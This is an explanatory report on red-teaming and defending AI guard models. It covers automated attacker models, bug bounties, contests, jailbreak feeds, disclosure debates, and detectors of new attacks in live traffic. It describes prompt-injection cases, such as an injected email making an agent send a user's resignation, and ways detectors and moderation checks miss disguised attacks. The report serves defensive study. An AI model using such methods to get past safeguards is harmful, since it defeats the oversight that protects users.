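Something similar had happened with the first generation. In February 2025, after the prototype survived thousands of hours of testing, Anthropic opened a public demo that covered chemical weapons. In a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one participant found a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told people at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out.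 Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could update a deployed system.

Another way to report a failed search is to give its cost. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes testing each of four models with 1,500 attacks built from more than 60 published techniques. FAR.AI spent about $58 for each universal jailbreak it found in Grok 4.5. It found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it puts the cost of finding one above $14,200. This figure is easier to interpret than "none found", but it applies only to FAR.AI's method, and someone with an unpublished technique might succeed for much less.

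Willison was disappointed in 2025 by the choice to count universal jailbreaks, because an attack that gets answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers at many steps to build a weapon. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. An attacker with a 60% chance of such an answer at each step would have only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten.

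This calculation treats the steps as independent and allows one try at each. A real attacker could try again or use a different jailbreak for each question, and an expert might be missing only one answer. The universal standard therefore makes most sense for attackers with little knowledge of their own, and partial jailbreaks are still worth recording.

### How developers automate the attacks

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that manual red-teaming could not keep up with the pace of model development. Their system continuously attacks past, current and future versions of Gemini. Like OpenAI's systems below, it is mostly used to test main models against prompt injection, but a developer can run the same kind of continuous testing on a guard model.

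In one of DeepMind's methods, an attacker model proposes an instruction to hide in an email or calendar entry. Software places the instruction in a simulated task, runs Gemini and estimates how close the attack came to succeeding. A second model suggests changes, and the loop repeats. Software must be able to check whether an attack succeeded, so DeepMind defines success as Gemini calling a particular function and passing it a fictional user's private data. Creating a highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

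OpenAI also trains a model to attack Atlas, its browser with an agent that clicks and types for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training this attacker with reinforcement learning, in which it tries many attacks and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can test a draft in a simulator, which returns the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the draft and test it again. This gives it an advantage over outsiders, who don't see the agent's full reasoning. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the attacker had planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

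In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, an attacker model it trained at the same time as a varied group of defender models (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). The attacker earns a reward when it makes a defender fail. Defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack while still finishing the user's task, so they can't win by refusing everything. In OpenAI's recreation of an earlier public contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

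Anvil's results are more relevant to guard models. 智东西 reports that in one paid campaign against a biology classifier, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. In 23 of the 24 combinations in its biology tests, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than people had. In cybersecurity, it broke through the safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. These are Anthropic's claims about its own tool, but they are easier to believe because they are also evidence against its own safeguards.

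### How successful attacks reach the defence

To train a main model on a successful attack, the developer also has to show it the correct response. Shi and colleagues insert a working injection into a simulated conversation and run Gemini again with an extra warning in its prompt. They keep the answer only if Gemini ignores the injection and does what the user asked, then fine-tune Gemini on the attacks paired with these safe answers. Another model rewrites the successful attacks for new situations, turning a small number into many thousands.

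Training a guard model on attacks requires only a label for each one, along with harmless examples to prevent false alarms. For the first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic gave an LLM descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, asked it for new attacks and added the results to the training data.

OpenAI trains new versions of the Atlas agent mainly on attacks that still work against it, and by December 2025 it had released one of these versions to all Atlas users. Successful attacks also led OpenAI to change monitoring and other safeguards around the model. The company can also copy techniques it sees real attackers use and run them through the same process.

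OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks while training GPT-5.6. One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections worked on the new model.

Results from old attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Shi and colleagues took 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0 and ran them on Gemini 2.5, which had gone through the new training. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But when they developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the average success rate across their main tests was 42%, compared with 89% for Gemini 2.0. The strongest method still succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar task, which used a tool that DeepMind had left out of training. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced this to 6.2%, so training and the warning together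 worked far better than training alone in this task.

Attacks developed against an undefended model are still worth running against a defended one. In a separate test of eight defences, including several classifiers, Shi and colleagues compared these attacks with ones adapted to each defence. The adapted attacks did at least as well in 16 of 24 cases, but the unadapted ones did better in the other eight. An automated search for attacks can get stuck when a defence gives it misleading feedback, even if the defence is weak.

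OpenAI's 0.05% figure has a similar limitation, because OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red can still revise its attacks during a test, and the test environments were kept out of training. A fairer test would use a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself.

### Where automated attackers repeat themselves

When GPT-Red finds a new kind of attack, it tries many versions to see which works best. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, calls it "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered." Trying many versions helps a developer measure how serious a weakness is and produce training examples. But a thousand versions of one attack may all exploit the same weakness, so the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many weaknesses the developer has found.

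Reinforcement learning can encourage this repetition. If the attacker is rewarded only for success, a variation on a familiar attack earns as much as a new kind of attack and is usually easier to find. Training the defenders at the same time helps, because a familiar attack stops earning rewards once they learn to resist it. OpenAI says GPT-Red found a type of prompt injection that its researchers had not seen before. Systems that start from descriptions of known techniques, or rewrite earlier successes, are more likely to produce attacks similar to those the developer already has.

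The scenarios and scoring rules also limit what an attacker can find. A system rewarded for stealing data won't report harms that its scoring rules leave out, such as the gambling requests in the earlier bank example.

Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming alongside automated tests, because a developer that relies only on automated tests may tune its guard to a limited set of cases. OpenAI also still uses human testers. The two approaches can work well together. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage cascade combined their own skill with automated tools.

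## What do outside researchers contribute?

The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage cascade worked outside the company's paid programme. Developers can pay for findings like theirs in several ways. A bug bounty pays for each valid report of a particular kind, and the report goes to the company that set up the bounty. A contest offers prizes for beating prepared scenarios. Many people attack the same systems at once, which lets the organiser compare the results. A commercial feed collects attacks from researchers and sells them to subscribers, including guard developers without a bounty.

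### What the bounties pay for

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for AI risks that don't count as ordinary security flaws. One of these is agent hijacking, in which an attacker's text takes over someone else's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private data. To qualify, the hijacking must work at least 50% of the time. Other categories include leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning and ways of evading account bans. Infosecurity Magazine reports that researchers submit their findings through the bounty platform Bugcrowd. They can earn up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

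The 50% rule lets OpenAI's staff check a report in a few attempts, but it excludes less reliable attacks that could still do a lot of harm if someone planted the same instructions in many emails.

OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks as such. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few jailbreaks would meet the second condition, because the remedy for a prompt that a classifier misses is usually more training data, not a single repair. The bounty can therefore give a guard developer working prompt injections but not many jailbreaks.

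OpenAI runs private campaigns to find jailbreaks for particular kinds of harm, such as biological risk. In July OpenAI (2026) made its biology campaign permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To earn it, a tester must find a universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge. Partial successes may earn smaller rewards. Applicants must describe their experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

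Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets similar terms for attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers. It offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets answers to a set of questions about biological threats, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Testers get free access to Anthropic's most advanced model with the same classifiers that protect the public version, so they test safeguards in current use. Anthropic has also opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, though its announcement mentions no rewards.

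Anthropic raised its top reward from $15,000 in an earlier programme to $25,000 in a later round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Rewards probably have to rise as guards improve, because a bounty pays nothing for an unsuccessful search. If a jailbreak takes ten times as long to find, average pay per hour falls by 90% unless the reward goes up.

Average pay was already modest in Anthropic's public demo of February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams shared $55,000. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on the demo, so Anthropic paid less than $15 per hour of attack, and most people earned nothing. One winning team had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline case, and the other two passed all eight levels with several separate jailbreaks. Separate jailbreaks like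 these may earn little in the current programmes, which concentrate on universal ones.

The rewards also steer testers towards a few subjects. Testers have much more reason to tell the developer when they get a chatbot to help with a biological weapon than when they get it to help with fraud. A guard developer that relied on bounties would learn a lot about its weaknesses in biology but little about everyday misuse.

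### Gray Swan's contest

Contests can attract people who would never apply to a private programme. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched a redesigned Arena, its online platform where people compete to make AI models break their rules (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The relaunch came with the company's largest competition so far, which offered $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

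A successful attack does no real damage because contestants plant their instructions in simulated environments. Every model in the public Arena has its safeguards switched on, so a win shows that the whole system failed but doesn't show how any particular classifier would have performed.

The sponsors presumably receive the successful attacks in return for their money. It is less clear whether other companies can get them, which matters to independent guard developers because they protect models made by many suppliers. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies. Selected participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no safeguards.

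Kahn's interview with Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, suggests that good contestants are becoming harder to find. When the Arena opened in September 2024, skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the most successful participant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical work, and Fredrikson said fewer people are now able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's online community, and he said the number would be falling if Gray Swan had not worked to keep them interested. The new version includes training for beginners because he believes a student without a technical background can still become competent fairly quickly.

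### What 0DIN sells

0DIN, part of Mozilla, runs a bug bounty for attacks on many companies' models and sells what it learns. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Feed*, each report names the affected models, classifies the attack, gives sample prompts and answers, and explains why the attack worked. It also includes a signature that combines keywords, a comparison of meaning and a check by an LLM. Some reports come with a probe, an automated test customers can run on their own systems.

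0DIN tests each attack and reports a reproducibility score, a separate score for each model using a system called JEF, and the attack's sensitivity to temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Its description of the feed doesn't explain how it calculates these scores. Subscribers need that explanation because an attack that works once in ten attempts calls for a different response than one that works every time.

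Free users can see the dashboard and basic facts about each report, and can download packs of probes. Only paying customers get the prompts and answers. 0DIN also publishes shorter versions of some findings in its *Public Disclosures*, which describe each attack in general terms and list its severity and highest test score. One entry has a severity of "Low" and a score of 82, so a high score evidently doesn't mean that 0DIN considers an attack dangerous.

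Findings spread much further through a feed than through a private bounty. If a tester reports a jailbreak to Anthropic under a non-disclosure agreement, a company that makes guard models for banks may never hear of it. If the jailbreak were in 0DIN's feed instead, that company could buy the report and test the attack immediately.

### What SusFactor learned from the reports

0DIN also uses the submissions to train its own guard model. *SusFactor*, by Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, describes a classifier with 560 million parameters that scores each prompt from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for flagging it. On a laptop's processor, it takes from 61 milliseconds for a short prompt to 322 milliseconds for the longest it accepts. All five authors work for 0DIN, so these are a vendor's results for its own product.

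0DIN developed SusFactor from a model it had trained to recognise similar jailbreaks, which helped its reviewers spot duplicate submissions. The company then trained SusFactor on 68,935 prompts, of which 28% were attacks. Most of the attacks came from the public dataset WildJailbreak, and 3,426 came from the feed. To reduce false alarms, the company included 25,000 harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

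Silverstein and colleagues tested SusFactor on prompts from two public benchmarks that they had kept out of the training data. The JailbreakBench prompts were 338 attacks that had worked against older models and 100 harmless requests. The other 1,699 prompts came from WildGuardTest and had been labeled by human annotators. The table shows each guard's error rates at its default setting.

| Guard | JailbreakBench: attacks missed | JailbreakBench: harmless prompts flagged | WildGuardTest: attacks missed | WildGuardTest: harmless prompts flagged |
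|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SusFactor | 12.1% | 9.0% | 25.6% | 12.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 23.7% | 4.0% | 72.4% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.1% | 23.0% | 34.9% | 3.8% |
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 45.0% | 15.0% | 5.4% |
| Mistral Moderation | 7.7% | 39.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 32.8% | 17.5% | 55.8% | 8.5% |

On JailbreakBench, SusFactor is a reasonable compromise between missing attacks and flagging harmless prompts, but it is not clearly better than Meta's Prompt Guard 2. SusFactor had an AUROC of 0.954 and Prompt Guard 2 had one of 0.946, a difference well within the margin of error. AUROC is the probability that a guard gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt.

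On WildGuardTest, WildGuard made fewer errors of both kinds, but the same researchers created the guard and the test, which gave it an advantage. SusFactor flagged 24% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks but only 1% of the ordinary ones. Even a 1% false-positive rate is high for live traffic, where attacks are rare.

0DIN's more important claim is that the feed helps the model catch more attacks. When Silverstein and colleagues trained the same model without the 3,426 feed examples, the share of JailbreakBench attacks it missed rose from 12.1% to 77.5%. They stress that these examples made up only 5% of the training data, but the examples also made up 18% of the attacks in that data, and the training process sampled them about twice as often.

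Part of the increase comes from the fixed threshold of 0.5. Without the feed, the model rarely flagged anything, and its false positive rate on JailbreakBench fell from 9% to 1%. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell from 0.954 to 0.733, so the model had become much worse at distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts.

The detailed results don't fit 0DIN's explanation very well. Silverstein and colleagues argue that skilled people supply new, realistic attacks that synthetic data can't match. Yet about 269 of the 338 test attacks are plainly stated harmful requests followed by a string of nonsense optimised by a computer program. Going by the paper's percentages, SusFactor missed about 33 of these with the feed and 240 without it. The other 69 attacks are requests that an LLM has reworded in fluent English, and for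 these the number missed rose only from 8 with the feed to 22 without it.

So the feed helped most against machine-made attacks, which a developer could generate by the thousands itself. Researchers published one of the methods for making them in 2023. The experiment is good evidence that a guard performs badly when its training data lacks a class of attack, and that a feed can fill the gap. It is weaker evidence that the inventiveness of bounty hunters caused the improvement. A better test would use attacks that people submitted after 0DIN finished collecting the training data.

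Silverstein and colleagues also trained each version only once and used only English text. SusFactor isn't meant to detect instructions hidden in documents, so it wouldn't address the attacks in Gray Swan's contest. Silverstein and colleagues call SusFactor a "living defense" because the feed keeps growing, but all their results come from one snapshot of the feed. They plan to retrain it monthly or quarterly but haven't started.

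### Should researchers publish a jailbreak?

Some researchers ignore the bounties and publish what they find. One of the best known, who goes by the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator, announced on X in August 2025 that he had jailbroken GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, just after their release. He went public even though OpenAI had opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge for the same models, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025).

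In June 2026 Pliny claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that his examples didn't prove a jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The following month he said he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. This claim is unverified. Without the prompt, guard developers can't check whether the attack works or train a classifier to catch it.

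The main argument for publishing a jailbreak is that every defender can learn about it. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and the person who finds it may not know who else to tell. Publication also lets customers check a company's claims about its safeguards and pressures developers that don't respond to private reports.

Software security offers some support for this view. In its post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic notes that security researchers have long considered it beneficial to find flaws and disclose them responsibly, because defenders gain more from the information than attackers do. This argument applies less well to jailbreaks. A software company can release a patch before the details are published, and the patch protects anyone who installs it, but retraining a guard model doesn't guarantee that it will block the jailbreak.

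The strongest reason to report a jailbreak privately is that the guard's developer gets a chance to act before attackers do. An attacker can copy a published prompt in seconds, long before the developer can release an update. Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement also covers jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, perhaps because the details of an old attack could help someone devise a new one.

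But permanent secrecy has drawbacks for everyone else. Anthropic's bounty requires participants to get permission before disclosing a jailbreak or any details of the classifiers, while Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely. If Anthropic keeps a finding to itself, other guard developers have to discover the same weakness on their own, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic fixed it.

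Private reporting can make a jailbreak look less serious than it is. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero, even though other people could still find it. Developers that use such a scale should estimate how hard the technique was to find rather than rely on the reporter's discretion.

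A researcher can also publish a general description of a jailbreak and give the prompt only to the affected companies. 0DIN's public disclosures work similarly, except that paying subscribers can see the prompts too. This seems a sensible compromise for most jailbreaks, because other developers learn which type of attack to test for and attackers have to do some work to recreate the prompt. It is less useful when the idea is so simple that a general description reveals how to carry out the attack.

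Open-weight models are a harder case because their developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. A private report to OpenAI about GPT-OSS might improve the next release, but organisations running the current one would have to add their own protection, which they can do only if someone tells them about the attack.

### Legal protection and a place to report

Researchers who want to report privately often complain that they have no legal protection. To test a public chatbot's safeguards, they usually have to send requests that its terms of use forbid, so they risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Security researchers often rely on a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to pursue people who test its systems in good faith, but it isn't always clear whether this covers jailbreaking. For instance, HackerOne's record of Anthropic's former vulnerability disclosure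 programme lists the standard safe harbour, but a separate field for an AI safe harbour is empty. That doesn't prove AI testing was unprotected, but it gives a cautious researcher little reassurance.

Joining a bounty programme solves part of this problem because the company authorises the testing. In return, researchers accept the company's limits on what they can test and publish. People who haven't been accepted into a programme still face the problem, as do those who find a jailbreak by accident during normal use.

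Another complaint is that researchers have no common place to send their reports. OpenAI has separate programmes for safety, security and biology. Anthropic has its biology bounty, a security bounty and the HackerOne programme for Fable 5, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes an open form for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats. The two companies have at least seven routes between them, and someone whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to find the right contact at each.

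Some developers are harder to reach. Aliyeva's *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* describes how Mindgard, a British AI security company, found jailbreaks for two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July 2026 and wrote again after about a week. Moonshot later opened an internal review. With a shared channel and an agreed time limit for replies, researchers in Mindgard's position would know how long to wait before going public.

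After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said that the industry lacks a consistent way to assess and respond to jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). It is working on a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale could help companies agree on which reports are urgent, but researchers would still have to contact each company separately.

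## How are new attacks found in production traffic?

Attackers who keep a jailbreak secret still have to send it to the system they want to misuse, so a developer that can read this traffic may find attacks that nobody has published or reported. But attacks make up a tiny share of most traffic, and the developer most needs to find the ones that the guard model labelled as allowed. To find those, the developer needs some sign of an attack other than the guard's label.

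### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

Researchers need dated prompts to test whether a detector can keep up with changing attacks. Piet and colleagues considered real chatbot traffic the best test, but privacy restrictions prevented them from using it, so they built a dataset called JailbreaksOverTime from public sources. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot.

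About 900 of the jailbreaks come from posts on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. Piet and colleagues generated the other 3,000 to simulate what people might have sent. They started from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. They recovered 188 archived snapshots of the site and used the votes to track the popularity of 76 exploits. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. Each draw was equally likely to imitate a beginner, who tends to pick an exploit with many votes, or an experienced user, who tends to pick one that is gaining votes quickly. They then attached a different harmful request to each exploit.

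The simulation reproduces the rise and fall of popular exploits but not the small changes people make when they copy one. Its 3,000 prompts use only 76 exploits, so each exploit appears about 40 times on average, with only the harmful request changed. After an exploit's first few appearances, a retrained detector mostly has to recognise text it was already trained on.

### Retraining a detector on its own labels

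Without updates, a detector trained on the first month of this data ended up missing 5.5% of attacks. Having people label new prompts every week to update the detector is expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training, in which the detector labels the training data for its next version.

People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers fine-tune a small LLM with 3 billion parameters on them to serve as a detector. A week later, the detector labels all the new prompts. The researchers treat its labels as correct, add the prompts to the training data and retrain it. The new version labels the following week's prompts, and the cycle repeats with no further labeling by people.

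At a false positive rate of 0.1%, self-training cut the share of missed attacks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining every week on human labels for every prompt gave the same 0.3% in this dataset.

Self-training works here because the attacks change slowly. A new exploit usually shares enough wording with older ones for the detector to label it correctly, though with less confidence. Retraining on that label makes the detector more confident about the exploit and so better prepared for the next variation. But if an exploit is so different that the detector labels it harmless, retraining teaches the detector to repeat the mistake.

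The method also needs a good initial detector. When people labelled only the first week of data, self-training increased the share of attacks missed from 2.0% to 2.5% at a 1% false positive rate, but reduced it from 4.5% to 2.7% at a stricter 0.3% rate. Retraining less often made the results worse.

Attempts to save computing power caused similar problems. Piet and colleagues tried retraining the detector on only the half of the prompts it was least sure about. It then missed 2.2% of attacks, compared with 0.2% when they used all the prompts. They also tried freezing the LLM and training only a small classification layer on top. Self-training raised this detector's miss rate from 3.6% to 4.4%, while human labels reduced it to 0.1%. A detector that took less computing power to train could therefore keep up with the attacks, but only with human labels.

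All these results rest on assumptions that make the task easier. Piet and colleagues consider only attacks that people write by hand, that fit in one message and that work for many harmful requests. They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt their prompts to get past it. That was reasonable for prompts that people shared in 2023 to get past a chatbot's refusals, but not for paid testers and automated attackers, who attack a guard model directly and keep rewording a prompt until it gets through. The newest prompts date from December 2023, so attacks on current models and agents may change faster than those in this dataset did.

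### Testing what a suspicious prompt can do

Self-training can't find a completely new kind of attack, so Piet and colleagues developed a second method, active monitoring. It looks at a prompt's effect on a model rather than its wording, and it needs no training or human labels:

1. A moderation classifier from OpenAI checks the model's answer to the original prompt. If the answer is harmless, the process stops, which keeps the cost down because most answers are harmless.
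2. An LLM, GPT-4o-mini, separates the prompt into an exploit and a payload. It does this correctly about 95% of the time.
3. Software attaches the exploit to ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm. It sends them to Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model that normally refuses these requests.
4. The moderation classifier labels the type of harm in each answer. If the ten answers contain at least five different types, the system flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

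The system counts types of harm rather than harmful answers because a model sometimes ignores the substituted request and answers the original one again. This happens often with very long prompts and with jailbreaks written for a single purpose. All ten answers may then be harmful, but they count as only one type.

At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, since it ignores prompts whose answers look harmless. Piet and colleagues argue that this matters little, because failed attacks are not urgent and successful ones will probably be reused and caught later. This makes sense for exploits that spread widely but not for a private exploit used once. An attacker could also avoid the first check by having the model disguise its answer, as in the output obfuscation attacks on Anthropic's classifiers.

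The benefit of active monitoring is clearest with unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested active monitoring and the self-trained detector on jailbreaks from GCG and AutoDAN, which generate jailbreak text automatically and don't appear in JailbreaksOverTime. Of the attacks that produced a harmful answer, active monitoring caught 79% for GCG and 51% for AutoDAN, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. Active monitoring missed the rest mainly because GPT-4o-mini had trouble separating the exploit from the payload when part of the prompt was nonsense.

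The false alarms had two causes. Mistral sometimes answers a harmful request that contains no exploit, and then answers the substituted requests too. The moderation classifier flags harmless answers that contain words such as "wound" or "abuse". Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using active monitoring to alert analysts to possible new attacks rather than to retrain a classifier automatically.

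### Why most flags are false alarms

The number of flags analysts would have to read depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are attacks that obtain a harmful answer. These totals are invented, but the error rates below come from Piet and colleagues.

| | Active monitoring | Self-trained detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of attacks detected | 95.9% | 99.7% |
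| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attacks flagged | 959 | 997 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 99,990 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.95% | 9.1% |

If an analyst needs two minutes for each flag, active monitoring creates about 3,400 hours of work and the self-trained detector about 370.

The detector misses only three attacks in this example. In Piet and colleagues' data, active monitoring caught three-quarters of the successful attacks that the detector had missed, so it would find about two of these three, along with 100,000 false alarms. That is a small gain for so many false alarms when the attacks are familiar. But if all 1,000 attacks used GCG, the detector would catch about 140 and active monitoring about 790.

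Self-training is also harder when attacks are rare. Attacks make up about one in six prompts in JailbreaksOverTime, so nearly everything the detector labels as an attack is one. In the example above, ten of every eleven conversations it labels as attacks are harmless, and retraining on those labels could teach it to block more harmless conversations. A developer could use a much stricter threshold for training labels or have people check them, but either might exclude some of the new attacks that self-training is supposed to teach the detector. The experiment can't show how well the method would work when attacks are this rare.

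Even human labels can be too inaccurate. Swanda and colleagues point out that a developer can't achieve a very low false positive rate if its labels for harmless prompts have a higher error rate. Cisco combines labels from several LLMs, human reviewers, signatures and the original sources of the data. Reviewers see only a sample of the flagged prompts and near misses. Cisco samples more heavily from those that seem risky or novel, or that could affect many customers, and prioritizes flags from real customer traffic and prompts with borderline scores.

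Cisco also runs its stored prompts through other companies' guards and all its own signatures to help find missed attacks without anyone having to read all the traffic. If another guard flags a prompt that Cisco's guard passed, one of them is wrong. When an analyst writes a signature for a newly published attack, matches among older prompts can show that people were using the attack before it was published.

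Grouping similar prompts saves more work. If several hundred flagged prompts contain the same exploit, an analyst can read a few of them and judge the whole group. False alarms are probably more varied, so fewer of them will form large groups.

### Searching for unfamiliar topics

Sangfor uses grouping to look for harmful topics that its guard model has never learned about. Its update system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), first converts each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Conversations about similar things get similar lists. The system then measures how far each conversation is from the guard model's training data. Ming and colleagues define the score as

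*s*(*x*) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x′*))]

where *φ*(*x*) is the embedding of conversation *x*, and the sum covers the ten training examples *x′* closest to it. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and smaller when they differ. If a conversation's ten nearest examples have an average cosine of 0.9, its score is 0.1. If the average is only 0.6, the score rises to 0.4. The system compares each conversation with its nearest neighbours rather than all the training data because the data covers many topics, and an ordinary question about banking is far from most of them.

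The system scores every training example against the others and sets the threshold for unusual scores at the 99th percentile. It groups live conversations that score above the threshold and sends any group of at least 30 to Sangfor's security staff, who decide whether it is a new type of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. If they confirm a new harm, the examples become the starting point for new training data. The system recalculates the threshold after each update, so a topic stops counting as new once the guard has learned it.

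The minimum group size probably does much of the filtering. Even if live traffic looked exactly like the training data, about 1% of conversations would score above the threshold, or 100,000 out of 10 million. Most of these would be odd in unrelated ways and wouldn't form large groups. But the minimum would also prevent 29 similar requests for something dangerous from ever reaching a reviewer. The score also doesn't measure harm. If a bank launches a new kind of mortgage, customers' questions about it could form a group just as requests for gambling advice would.

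Ming and colleagues write that missing topics are found mainly through customers, like the bank that noticed the gambling requests. They added the distance score to find topics that nobody has named yet. They don't report in the main text how many new threats the score has found, so its practical value is unclear.

Sangfor doesn't use the score to find new jailbreak techniques. Ming and colleagues consider these too varied for reliable automatic detection, so staff collect them from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums. Active monitoring could help find new techniques, but it wouldn't find the gambling requests, because they contain no exploit that would work with other payloads. A developer therefore needs more than one method to find both kinds of gap in its traffic.

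### When an anomaly detector stays silent

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) describes a research guard model that can update itself after release. The researchers built it on GPT-2, an old and very small LLM, working with a toll-road company that wanted to protect its customer service chatbot. The system uses a single measure of how unfamiliar a prompt is. Whenever it detects an unusual prompt, it treats the prompt as a possible new jailbreak and fine-tunes the guard on it.

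It measures unfamiliarity with the Mahalanobis distance:

*d* = √[(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)]

Here *f* is the list of numbers that the guard model computes for a prompt, and *μ* is the average list for either the safe or the unsafe training prompts. Σ is a table of how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together, so a difference in a number that normally varies little counts for more. The system calculates the distance from *f* to each average and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is above a threshold, also set at the 99th percentile of the training data.

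Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten known types and 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. The detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were right, for an F1 score of 96.1%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. At that rate, it would raise about 350,000 false alarms on the 10 million conversations in the earlier example.

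The test was also fairly easy. The researchers had trained the model on 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unusual prompts. All the ordinary prompts in its training data had fewer than 100 characters, while many jailbreaks wrap the request in a much longer template, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise length.

Ming and colleagues later ran AdaptiveGuard on six threats from Sangfor's traffic. Its detector never flagged prompts from two of them, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation about physical harm, so AdaptiveGuard never learned from those prompts. A prompt of the first kind might slip a false claim about which country owns a territory into a trivial question about hot pot, with nothing strange in the wording. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score was 18.8 out of 100 for territorial misinformation and 70.1 for physical harm.

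The detector did flag prompts that used the three new jailbreak techniques, as well as gambling requests, but only 20% to 60% of each set. Gambling requests are as ordinary in form as the misinformation prompts, so this kind of detector can sometimes detect a new topic, but developers can't count on it.

This comparison comes from a competitor that chose the threats itself. It also doesn't show that Sangfor's distance score would have found the two types of misinformation, because people had already confirmed each threat before SESG started building training data for it.

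### From single prompts to whole campaigns

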